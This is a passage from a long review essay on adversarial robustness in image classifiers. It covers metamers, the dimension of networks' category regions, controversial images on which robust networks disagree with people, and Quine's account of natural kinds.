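A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet is stronger evidence that robustness alone does not determine how recognisable a network's metamers are. LowpassAlexNet smooths its activations before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, and adds noise to their output during training. Both were more robust than the original AlexNet, by about the same amount, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often. Its advantage was largest at intermediate stages, and metamers from its final stages improved little.

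The robustness test checks whether a network keeps its label for images that look the same to people, while the metamer test checks whether people keep their label for images that produce the same activations in the network. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a classifier that always returns the same answer. It is perfectly robust because no perturbation can change its output, but it treats all images as the same.

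How recognisable a network's metamers were to people was also largely unrelated to how well the network predicted brain responses. The correlations for late visual areas were modest, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. This fits the earlier finding that standard and robust networks can predict brain responses to natural images about equally well.

### When robustness adds invariance

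Adversarial training can even create excess invariance. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered some MNIST digits until people read them as different digits, without changing any pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard network agreed with people's new labels for 33% of these altered digits, while a network adversarially trained with the same limit agreed for none of them.

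One network in the study had a proof that its accuracy on the test digits could not fall below 87% for any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that such changes never change which digit an image shows. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within this limit, the network's labels matched people's on only 12% of them.

The problem comes from using pixel distance to decide which images should count as the same. For a distance to be safe at every perturbation budget, each image would have to be closer to all images of its own category than to any image of another category. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With this distance and one labelled example of each category, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest example.

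They also found that a feature can be predictive and more robust than it should be. The number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST and survives large perturbations, but it has little to do with what makes something an 8. A network that relies on it may keep classifying an image as an 8 after the shape has changed.

These results are compatible with the clearer metamers of robust vision networks. Tramèr and colleagues tested the networks' final labels on images within a limited distance of each digit, whereas metamers match all of the original image's activations at one stage of the network and can be any distance from that image. Robust ImageNet networks also typically train on perturbations of length up to about 3, while in one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, a perturbation of length 19 replaces a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. On digits, however, even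 training with small perturbations made networks miss more of the changes that people saw.

### Other ways of searching

A metamer search stops once the activations match, so it may find images that are fairly close to the original. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for more extreme cases. They took the output for one category, such as "cup", and looked for images that kept it high while differing as much as possible from a reference image at an earlier stage. If aₖ is the list of activations at that stage and u is the category's output, the search tries to

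maximise ‖aₖ(x) − aₖ(x₀)‖ while minimising |u(x) − u(x₀)|

Maximising the difference between pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising the difference at a middle stage of the network mainly changed texture and colour, and doing so at a deep stage changed things like the object's pose.

When 25 people sorted the images into 12 categories, they recognised the robust network's images more often than the standard network's at every stage. But the gap shrank at deeper stages, because the robust network's images became less recognisable and the standard network's became more recognisable. This robust network was trained with a limit on the total length of the perturbation. Images from another network, trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, stayed recognisable or became more recognisable at deep stages, but they were tested only on other networks. Tausani and colleagues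 used an image generator that tends to produce natural-looking pictures, which probably made the standard network's images clearer than an unrestricted search would have.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, altered a photograph's texture statistics at an early, middle or late layer of a robust ResNet-50, and adjusted the size of each change according to whether participants could detect it. Participants were less sensitive to changes at the early layer than at the late one, which Kamao and colleagues take as a sign that the network matches human vision less well at early layers.

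This result is compatible with the finding that late-stage metamers are the least recognisable, because the two experiments measure opposite mismatches. Kamao and colleagues found early-layer changes that the network responds to but people miss, which is oversensitivity. Feather and colleagues found excess invariance, in which images match at a late stage of the network but look completely different to people. A network can have both problems at different depths. The comparison between layers depends on how one scales the changes, and Kamao and colleagues measured them relative to the normal variation among photographs at each layer.

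### Invariances peculiar to one network

Different networks seem to ignore different things. Feather and colleagues found that other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Those networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of the invariances peculiar to a network and doesn't simply replace them with new ones.

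How well other networks recognised the metamers also strongly predicted how well people did, across 219 stages of vision networks and 144 stages of speech networks. Much of what makes a metamer unrecognisable to people is therefore specific to the network that produced it. People might have individual invariances too, but nobody can currently generate metamers for a single person's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that recognition doesn't inevitably produce such invariances, since changes in training and design reduced them in networks.

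If the invariances are specific to each network, an image that has to match several networks at once should be easier for people to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by switching between networks while searching for a matching image. With a set of four convolutional networks, late-stage metamers remained recognisable, as expected. A set of four standard vision transformers did not show the same improvement. Transformers may share some invariances that people lack, or the search may work less well on them.

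Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks and used no human participants, though they inspected the images themselves. Other networks are an imperfect substitute for people: they recognised only about 48% of the early-stage metamers on average, although the researchers describe early-stage metamers as recognisable for every set of networks.

Networks with related designs may share more invariances. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, used 80 networks from 15 design families to predict fMRI responses in two visual areas. For each photograph and family, they made one image that preserved the predictions of all the family's networks. They measured how much predictions for this image differed from those for the photograph, on a scale where 0 means no difference and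 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs. The average difference was 0.09 for networks in the family and 0.41 for networks in other families.

Part of this gap comes from the method, because the within-family test used the same networks as the search. A fairer test would leave one member of each family out of the search. The differences between families are more informative because they were highly consistent across sets of photographs. With an average of 0.41, other families' predictions changed less than half as much as they would for an unrelated photograph. In these visual areas, therefore, the invariances of models with different designs overlap considerably, and some pairs of families overlap more than others.

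## How much of image space a network assigns to one category

Each metamer shows only one mismatch between a network and people. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure the whole set of images that a network assigns to a category. They conclude that a standard network's "cat" category extends through almost all of image space, and that every photograph therefore has an adversarial example nearby.

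### Perceptual manifolds and their dimension

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a category c as the set of all images that the network puts in that category with more than 90% confidence:

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The term "manifold" is used loosely here, since in mathematics it means a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. To sample the set for category c, the researchers started from an image of random noise and changed its pixels by gradient ascent until the network's confidence in c passed 90%. They collected up to a million samples this way.

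They then estimate the samples' dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the images vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ₁ to λ_D of the images along D perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix):

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If three directions each have a variance of 10, the ratio is 30²/300 = 3. If the variances are 28, 1 and 1, the ratio is 900/786, or about 1.15, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

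The second measure compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the sample. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on a line, but only 3.5% further away in 20 dimensions. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so its high estimates are only lower bounds.

| Network and images | Values per image | Participation ratio, photographs of one category | Participation ratio, perceptual manifold | Neighbour estimate, photographs | Neighbour estimate, perceptual manifold |
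|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | – | – |
| CLIP, room and building scenes | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |

The first two networks are standard ones with no accuracy under attack. For ImageNet, the confidence threshold was 80%.

CLIP has no fixed categories, so Salvatore and colleagues used prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom". They counted an image as belonging to a prompt if its activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the prompt's. This threshold is strict, since real photographs score only about 0.3 against a prompt like "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. A prompt of random letters gave a perceptual manifold with the same dimension as the real prompts did, so the manifold's size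 evidently has little to do with what the prompt means. The samples for all the prompts, including the random letters, looked like noise.

The images that CLIP matches to a prompt include both pictures and noise, and the search method determines which turn up, so finding noise-like samples doesn't rule out pictures. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) also searched for images that match a prompt, but they built each image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels and adjusted all the layers together. They obtained recognisable volcanoes and winter streets without training CLIP any further.

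### Why a set that fills the space is close to every image

A wire stretched across a room is far from most points in the room, while a crumpled sheet that fills the room is close to all of them. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise by modelling a perceptual manifold as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point in image space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

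(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each of these adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term applies when the ellipsoid is too short to reach the image in the directions it does have.

In simulations with D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives about 11 for full dimension because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Two random images have an expected squared distance of 512, so a low-dimensional ellipsoid is about as far from a random image as another random image is.

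A squared distance of 50 is still much too large for an adversarial example, since an attack that changes each CIFAR-10 value by at most 8/255 has a squared length of at most about 3. The model therefore explains why distance falls as dimension rises, but not why real adversarial examples are so close.

The formula also implies that a set comes close to every image only if it is long in most directions, so having many dimensions is not enough. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but radii of only 0.1 has an expected squared distance of about 507, nearly the same as for a single point.

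Earlier geometric explanations of adversarial examples did not require a network's categories to fill image space. *Adversarial Spheres* studied classifiers that separate two concentric spheres in d dimensions. If a classifier mislabels even a small fixed fraction of one sphere, a typical point on that sphere is within a distance proportional to 1/√d of an error, so in high dimensions a small set of errors can be close to almost every point on the sphere.

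Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, started from the idea that photographs occupy a thin, low-dimensional part of image space. A classifier can be right everywhere on that part and wrong just beside it, and more directions lead off it as the space gains dimensions. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, added that training pulls the boundary between two categories close to the photographs, then dents it slightly to put each training image on the correct side. In this model, the shortest way across the boundary leads away from the photographs rather than towards those of the other category, which would explain why perturbations look like noise.

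### Eighteen networks of different robustness

If large perceptual manifolds cause adversarial examples, more robust networks should have smaller manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly robust ones from RobustBench. The manifolds' dimension fell as accuracy under attack rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from random noise to the manifold rose from almost zero to about 600. Distances from photographs were similar but slightly shorter. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trends.

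Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a neighbour estimate of about 150, compared with about 10 and 24 for photographs. The figures also varied between categories, and the researchers looked at samples from each:

| Accuracy under attack | Participation ratios | Appearance of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None recognisable |
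| 60.0% | 289 (horse) and 307 (dog) | These two recognisable |
| 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog) and 140 (horse) | These three recognisable |

Salvatore and colleagues call the recognisable samples "sparks of alignment". They alone judged whether the samples were recognisable. Intermediate robustness evidently does little to make samples recognisable, since none of the samples from the network with 43.2% accuracy under attack resembled its category.

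Sets of images can have a similar dimension but vary in different ways. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in each network's samples with those in photographs. For the most robust networks, the directions matched only slightly better than chance.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that reliance on non-robust features can't explain why robust networks compress the whole perceptual manifold. But their geometric explanation is compatible with the one based on non-robust features, because it describes where a category lies in image space, not which patterns move an image into that category.

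### The effect of starting from noise

The figure of 3,060 depends heavily on the sampling method. A million images of random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly short of 3,072 because the sample is finite. The standard network's samples are therefore almost as varied as the noise they started from, because gradient ascent had to change each image only slightly.

The samples fill the space because the network's category lies close to every starting point, so their high dimension is a consequence of the short distances and can't independently explain them. The same applies to the 18 networks. A robust network requires larger changes to the noise, and if these changes share a pattern, such as the outline of a horse, the samples become more alike and the participation ratio falls. We should therefore expect some correlation between robustness, distance and dimension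 from the method alone.

The fixed 90% threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident about the CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. The threshold therefore excludes most ordinary photographs from a robust network's perceptual manifold. Adjusting it to each network's usual confidence would make the robust networks' manifolds larger.

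An earlier method, which doesn't start from noise, also supports the high figure for standard networks. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) chose a number of dimensions and took a random flat slice of that size through a training photograph from another category. They then searched the slice for an image that the network assigned to the target category. In a room, a line and a plane usually meet because their dimensions add up to three, while two lines usually miss each other. Similarly, if a slice needs about d* dimensions to meet the category, the category has about D − d* dimensions, where D is the number of dimensions in image space. For CIFAR-10, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough, so each category had more than 3,000 of the 3,072 dimensions.

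However, Fort and colleagues found that better networks usually had categories of higher dimension. The dimension was higher in networks that were wider, had more training images or were more robust to random noise, and lower in networks that had memorised shuffled labels and so could not classify new photographs. These networks were not adversarially trained, so the result doesn't contradict the trend across the 18 networks. But it shows that a low dimension is not by itself a sign that a network's categories are closer to human ones.

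### Photographs are not all the images people would call a cat

A more basic problem with the comparison is that it uses different sets of images for people and networks. Salvatore and colleagues define the human perceptual manifold as the natural images that people would confidently put in a category, and estimate its dimension from photographs. For networks, they consider every possible image. If they had used only photographs for both, the standard CIFAR-10 network's manifold would have had nearly the same dimension as the human one, since the network classifies 94.78% of test photographs correctly.

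Even for photographs, the dimension is uncertain. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used. They estimated 7 to 13 for handwritten digits, but a method based on image generators gives 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, according to *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025). Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, also used image generators, and found that their estimates for photographs changed with the generator's design. Nobody knows the true value, but an error of a factor of ten would still leave photographs far below 3,060.

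The choice to count only photographs matters much more. People still see a cat when invisible noise is added to a picture of one. The noise can point in any direction, so the set of images that people call cats has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell make the same point about a thin tube around any set of images, which always has the full dimension of the space. Every network's perceptual manifold, including the most robust network's, also has full dimension in this sense, because the network's confidence changes gradually and a small enough change to an image can't take that confidence below the threshold.

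Invisible noise by itself, however, barely changes the comparison. It adds so little variance that the participation ratio for photographs would stay at about 10. The neighbour estimate is more sensitive to noise. If the sample contained many noisy copies of each photograph, the nearest neighbours would differ only in their noise and the estimate would rise sharply. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) explains that such estimates depend on the scale at which the data are examined.

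Visible noise raises the participation ratio more. Suppose someone shrinks ImageNet cat photographs to a sixteenth of the image's area and fills the rest with random noise. People would still see a cat in each image, but if pixel values vary as much in the photographs as in the noise, the participation ratio rises from 20 to about 5,000. These images are only a small part of what people would call pictures of cats, so 20 greatly understates the variety that people accept.

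A fairer comparison would start from noise for people as well. Gaziv and colleagues came close to this in their steering experiment, which included a test that started from random noise and allowed changes of length 30. People chose the intended category 70% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Two random images of this size are about 158 apart. In the ellipsoid model, a set within a distance of 30 of a typical image must have at least 145,000 of the 150,528 dimensions.

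Given this result, the contrast between 20 dimensions and 130,000 can't be taken as a measure of how far networks differ from people. Still, the result doesn't mean that human categories are that large, because the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories, and choosing "dog" from a short list is a much weaker response than confidently seeing a dog.

The claim that networks accept exponentially more images than people is also unproven, because sets with the same dimension can have very different volumes. A cube with sides 0.9 times as long as those of CIFAR-10's image space has the same 3,072 dimensions but less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the volume. Salvatore and colleagues may well be right that the networks' categories are far larger, since networks confidently label images that people see only as noise. But to show it, they would have to apply the same measurement to the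 set of images that people accept.

The difference is smaller when measured by distance. The panda perturbation had a length of at most about 1.5, while changing what people see took a length of about 30, roughly 20 times as much. An attack that could follow the gradients of human vision might change what people see with a shorter perturbation.

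## Images on which robust networks disagree

Whole categories are hard to compare because nobody can search through all the images that people would call a cat. Researchers can instead find images that two networks classify differently and ask people how they classify them. A controversial stimulus is an image built so that two networks confidently assign it to different categories. If one network labels it a 7 and the other a 3, at most one can match people's judgment, and neither does if people see no digit.

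Ordinary photographs are a much weaker test. Two networks that each classify 95% of photographs correctly must agree on at least 90% of them, whatever features they rely on. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces that the camera leaves in the image. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment, so this network could match people's labels more often than one that relies on the animals' appearance. Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024), in *Let's disagree to agree*, found that only a minority of photographs produced strong disagreement among 1,355 vision models.

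Controversial stimuli also require fewer assumptions than adversarial examples. An attacker has to assume that people still see the original category, which may be false if the perturbation is large. When two networks disagree about an image, at least one is wrong whatever people see, so researchers can make the images first and collect human judgements afterwards.

### Digits and small photographs

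Golan and colleagues started from random noise and changed the pixels by gradient ascent to raise a score. For networks A and B and categories a and b, the score is the smallest of four numbers:

min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

Here p_A(a) is the probability that network A gives to category a. Suppose A gives "7" a probability of 0.95 and "3" a probability of 0.02, while B gives "3" 0.90 and "7" 0.15. The four numbers are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.85, so the score is 0.85. The probabilities for different categories need not add up to 1, so a network can give all of them a low probability.

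In the first experiment, 30 people saw 720 images, each designed to make two of nine digit classifiers disagree, along with 100 ordinary digits. In the second, 60 people each saw 420 images made with seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, along with 60 ordinary photographs. Participants in both experiments rated how likely each of the ten categories was to be present. Golan and colleagues then correlated these ratings with each classifier's probabilities.

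Images on which two standard networks disagreed looked meaningless to people, even when one was a digit network that had also trained on letters, scrambled digits and pieces of photographs as examples of non-digits. When a standard digit network was paired with one trained to resist perturbations of limited length, the images contained traces of real digits, and people tended to agree with the robust network.

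| Classifier | Correlation with people, controversial images | Correlation with people, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Digits: standard network (small VGG) | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Digits: robust network, limit on each pixel | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Digits: robust network, limit on total length | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Digits: model of how each digit looks | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10: standard network (Wide-ResNet) | 0.16 | 0.80 |
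| CIFAR-10: robust network, limit on each pixel | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10: robust network, limit on total length | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10: network that also models which images are likely | 0.35 | 0.83 |

On the controversial CIFAR-10 images, the robust networks' correlation with people was about twice the standard network's. On ordinary photographs, it was lower than the standard network's, probably because the robust networks make more mistakes. On digits, the benefit depended on the kind of adversarial training. The network trained with a limit on the change to each pixel did slightly worse than two standard networks, which scored 0.49 and 0.50.

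None of the classifiers predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. In an interview with Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte says this is the usual outcome.

The search probably favours a robust network over a standard one, as it did with Skrill and colleagues' synthetic sounds. Changing the robust network's output requires content that people can see, so most of what they see in the finished image belongs to that network's category.

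Pairing two robust networks gives a fairer comparison, but only one of the 21 pairs in the second experiment was of this kind, so it barely affects the averages. Images on which two robust networks disagreed were often unrecognisable to people, according to a later paper that Golan co-wrote.

Participants in the second experiment also had a reason to look for faint resemblances. In a pilot, some people had rated every category at zero for any image that didn't look natural, so the researchers told participants that each image contained hints of at least one category and offered a bonus for detecting hard-to-recognise objects. A high rating for "frog" may therefore mean only that something in the image reminded a person of a frog.

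### Searching among recognisable pictures

Unrecognisable images are a poor test of where a network's boundary between two categories lies, because training teaches a classifier to tell ships from frogs but not to tell either from an image with no recognisable object. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November 2026, Itay Reznik, Moshe Sipper, Raz Lapid and Tal Golan therefore searched the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs.

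BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a list of category weights into a picture. Reznik and colleagues searched over 130 numbers, of which 128 were BigGAN's usual random inputs and two controlled the mixture of two chosen categories. They kept the random inputs within the range that BigGAN had typically received in training. If network f should assign the picture x to category A and network g should assign it to category B, the search lowers

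−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

With both probabilities at 0.99, this comes to 0.02. With one at 0.99 and the other at 0.1, it comes to 2.31, so the search can't succeed with a high probability from only one network.

The search runs for up to 500 rounds. Each round tries 22 sets of numbers and shifts the next round towards the ones that did best. The search uses no gradients, so it also works on a network whose gradients are a poor guide to its behaviour.

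The four networks were two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All were adversarially trained on ImageNet with image changes limited to 4/255 per pixel value, and they classified between 42.2% and 62.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack. The researchers used eight categories, including lion, tailed frog, race car and container ship, which allow 56 ways of assigning different targets to two networks. With three images for each assignment and six pairs of networks, there were 1,008 images.

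Each of the 60 participants judged 168 images without a time limit. For each one, they chose between the two networks' labels, without knowing where these came from, and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image.

People mostly agreed with one another. Each person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On images made so that each network would disagree with another network, ResNet-101 agreed with people 51.3% of the time, ConvNeXt-L 50.8%, Swin-L 49.3% and ViT-B 48.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

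Ambiguous pictures don't explain these figures. When all ten people chose the same category for an image, the networks agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while other people's majority choice was right about 93% of the time. On a measure that also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly, and the transformers showed no clear match.

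The pictures may still contain traces of both categories, since the search mixed them. A network that chooses "lion" where everyone chooses "garbage truck" could be relying on patterns that people overlook, or it could be giving more weight than people do to features they can also see. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether the search guarantees the result

The method guaranteed that the four networks' agreement with people would average 50%, as the reported figures do. The two networks compared on each image always gave opposite answers, and people had to choose one of those answers, so every human choice matched exactly one network. Each network was also used for the same number of images.

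But the method allows scores far from 50%. If people had the same category boundaries as Swin-L, it would match about 86% of their choices and the other three networks would average about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by using each network's probabilities to simulate participants' choices, adding enough variation to make the simulated participants as inconsistent as the real ones. The network used to generate the choices matched 85.5% to 87.9% of them. The experiment could therefore have identified a network with human category boundaries, but none of the four had them.

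However, 50% agreement doesn't measure how often a robust network disagrees with people. If two networks each misclassified one in a thousand of BigGAN's pictures, and never the same ones, a search for disagreements would return only those rare pictures. Each network would be wrong on about half of them, so both would score about 50% despite matching people on almost all of BigGAN's pictures.

The real disagreements were fairly easy to find. Eight runs of the search for each combination of networks and categories produced 991 of the 1,008 images. But each run tried thousands of pictures, so this success rate does not show how common the disagreements are.

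### Networks that took no part in the search

Each of the original four networks agreed with people more often on images designed to make two other networks disagree, at rates from 64.6% to 72.0%. The researchers then tested another 17 robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench on all the images, and these agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. Much of the mismatch is therefore specific to the network that the search targeted, as with Feather and colleagues' metamers.

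The remaining gap is still large. A network might disagree with the majority and yet resemble some individual people, so Reznik and colleagues also compared individuals:

| Comparison over the same images | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 81.3% |
| A person and one of the 17 networks | 67.3% |
| Two of the 17 networks | 67.2% |

The first two rows differ by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Guessing gives 50% agreement, and the networks' agreement with people exceeded that level by only a little more than half as much as people's agreement with one another did.

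This comparison puts networks at a disadvantage relative to people, because the search chose images on which robust networks disagree and because the 17 networks have similar designs and training. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people might also show weaknesses on images designed to make two particular people disagree, though nobody can yet make such images.

The 17 networks agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people. Qian and colleagues, by contrast, found that robust networks arrange photographs within a category in much the same way. The choice of images probably explains part of the difference, because images on which two robust networks disagree are likely to produce disagreement among others. Searching for disagreement also excludes any image that both networks misclassify in the same way, so this method would tend to miss a departure from human perception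 that all robust networks shared.

Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones did not agree with people noticeably more. The two measures of agreement with people had correlations between −0.31 and 0.15 with the number of weights, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, and none was statistically significant. With so few networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one. Because all the networks were robust, the study can't show whether adversarial training made them agree with people more than standard networks do.

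### Robustness near photographs and elsewhere

Reznik and colleagues argue that their results arise because adversarial training directly constrains the boundaries between categories only within a small distance of each training photograph. With a limit of 4/255 per pixel value, an ImageNet perturbation has a length of at most about 6, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Most of the images between photographs, including many that people classify easily, therefore lie outside the regions that the training directly constrains.

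Golan and colleagues had made the related argument that robustness to small changes is a convenient substitute for human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to consult at every step of training. A network can be robust to small changes and still classify other images in ways that make no sense to people. The substitute can fail even within the permitted distance, as it did for Tramèr and colleagues' digit network, which was provably robust to changes that people could see.

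This explanation is compatible with the gains from adversarial training in other experiments. In the steering experiment of Gaziv and colleagues, the search had to push only one robust network towards a category, and the most effective changes were usually visible to people too. A search for controversial images must also push a second network towards a different category. It therefore favours changes that affect one network and not the other, which depend on whatever is peculiar to each network.

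The explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. A direct test would vary how far the images are from real photographs and measure whether robust networks agree less with people as that distance grows. The findings also may not extend to other kinds of robustness, since every network was trained to resist changes limited in size at each pixel.

The training loss may give too little guidance on images far from photographs, in which case a network might do better if it also learned which images are likely to occur. Golan and colleagues' experiment included a CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture as the standard Wide-ResNet but with this additional training goal. Its correlation with people on controversial images was 0.35, compared with 0.16 for the standard Wide-ResNet. Adversarial training reduced the robust networks' agreement with people on ordinary photographs,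 but this network showed no such reduction. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying this approach on ImageNet, where its effect on category boundaries is still unknown.

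## What the experiments imply about natural properties

A network can label ordinary photographs about as well as people do and still treat images that look very different to people as alike. Philosophers disagree about whether the network's or people's judgements of similarity could match the real resemblances between things. Much of the discussion goes back to W. V. Quine's essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), which treats human judgements of similarity as a product of evolution that science can improve on.

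### Quine's innate standard of similarity

Quine argued from how animals learn. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. It must already treat some things as more alike than others, since otherwise the reward would encourage it to respond equally to everything. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes Quine's conclusion that a standard of similarity is "in some sense innate".

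Quine thought natural selection explains why this standard works, since creatures whose expectations usually fail tend to die before they reproduce. In a longer version of the paper on artefacts, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner applies this to Goodman's example, arguing that people see green things as alike because recognising green things was useful to their ancestors.

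If the time t in the definition of "grue" is still in the future, every emerald that people's ancestors saw was both green and grue, so creatures that tracked grue would have survived just as well as creatures that tracked green. Quine's account therefore needs a further assumption, perhaps that evolution more easily produces a brain that responds to green than one that also tracks the date.

Quine expected each science to replace the innate standard of similarity with its own, according to Khalidi's *Naturalizing Kinds* (2013). "Color is king in our innate quality space", Quine wrote, but colours matter little to physics. Chemists would compare samples by their molecules, and biologists would compare organisms by their common ancestors or genes. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine wrote that things are similar in this later sense to the degree that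 they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine". He thought the general notion of similarity would disappear from a fully mature science.

Khalidi objects that the notion of a natural kind could survive this change. If chemists end up with categories that support predictions and explanations, those categories are good candidates for natural kinds, whether or not anyone still talks about similarity. Khalidi also finds Quine unclear on whether everyday categories would eventually disappear or remain in everyday use.

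A neural network also starts with something like Quine's standard of similarity, because its architecture and training procedure make some patterns easier to learn than others. But natural selection did not shape this standard, and the network has no science to correct it later.

### Two rules for one set of labels

A simplified version of the relabelling experiment shows how a network's starting preferences matter. Let v be +1 if the visible animal in a picture is a cat and −1 if it is a dog. Let p be +1 if the picture contains a faint pixel pattern that goes with cats and −1 if it contains the one that goes with dogs. In ordinary photographs v and p always match, but an attacker can reverse p without changing v. The table shows the outputs of three possible rules.

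| Picture | v | p | Follow the visible animal | Follow the pattern | Name the other animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | +1 | +1 | cat | cat | dog |
| Ordinary dog | −1 | −1 | dog | dog | cat |
| Cat, perturbed and relabelled "dog" | +1 | −1 | cat | dog | dog |
| Dog, perturbed and relabelled "cat" | −1 | +1 | dog | cat | cat |

A network can fit every label on ordinary photographs by following either the visible animal or the pattern, and every label on the relabelled pictures by following the pattern or by naming the other animal. In both cases, more pictures of the same kind would not eliminate either rule, because the two rules give the same label to every picture.

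The parallel with grue holds here because the evidence fits both rules equally well, the rules make different predictions about other cases, and something besides the evidence has to select one. The replications showed that small differences in the set-up can change which rule a network mostly follows.

The parallel fails in other respects. Nobody today can examine an emerald that will first be observed after t, but an experimenter can make a picture in which v and p disagree and see which one a network follows. People also expect "grue" to fail for every emerald first observed after t, whereas the pattern keeps predicting the right category in new photographs. And "grue" combines two colours, while the pattern may be as uniform as a texture. The case is closer to an ordinary confusion between two things that usually occur together. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human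 Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) mentions networks that tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Photographs of huskies in snow would show whether a network was using the animal or the snow.

Some non-robust features are much more like grue, including the ones that Nakkiran constructed purely by definition. Buckner makes a similar comparison for Goh's mixtures of a reliable feature with a fragile, useless one. Such a mixture is arbitrary in the same way as grue, and a simpler feature would always predict at least as well. But these mixtures alone can't produce the result with permuted labels.

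There may also be no right answer for some altered pictures. Buckner argues in his longer paper that there is usually no fact about what artificially generated images really depict. This is plausible for an image that starts from random noise, but less convincing for the panda, because light from a panda made the photograph, and changing each pixel value by one step doesn't alter that history.

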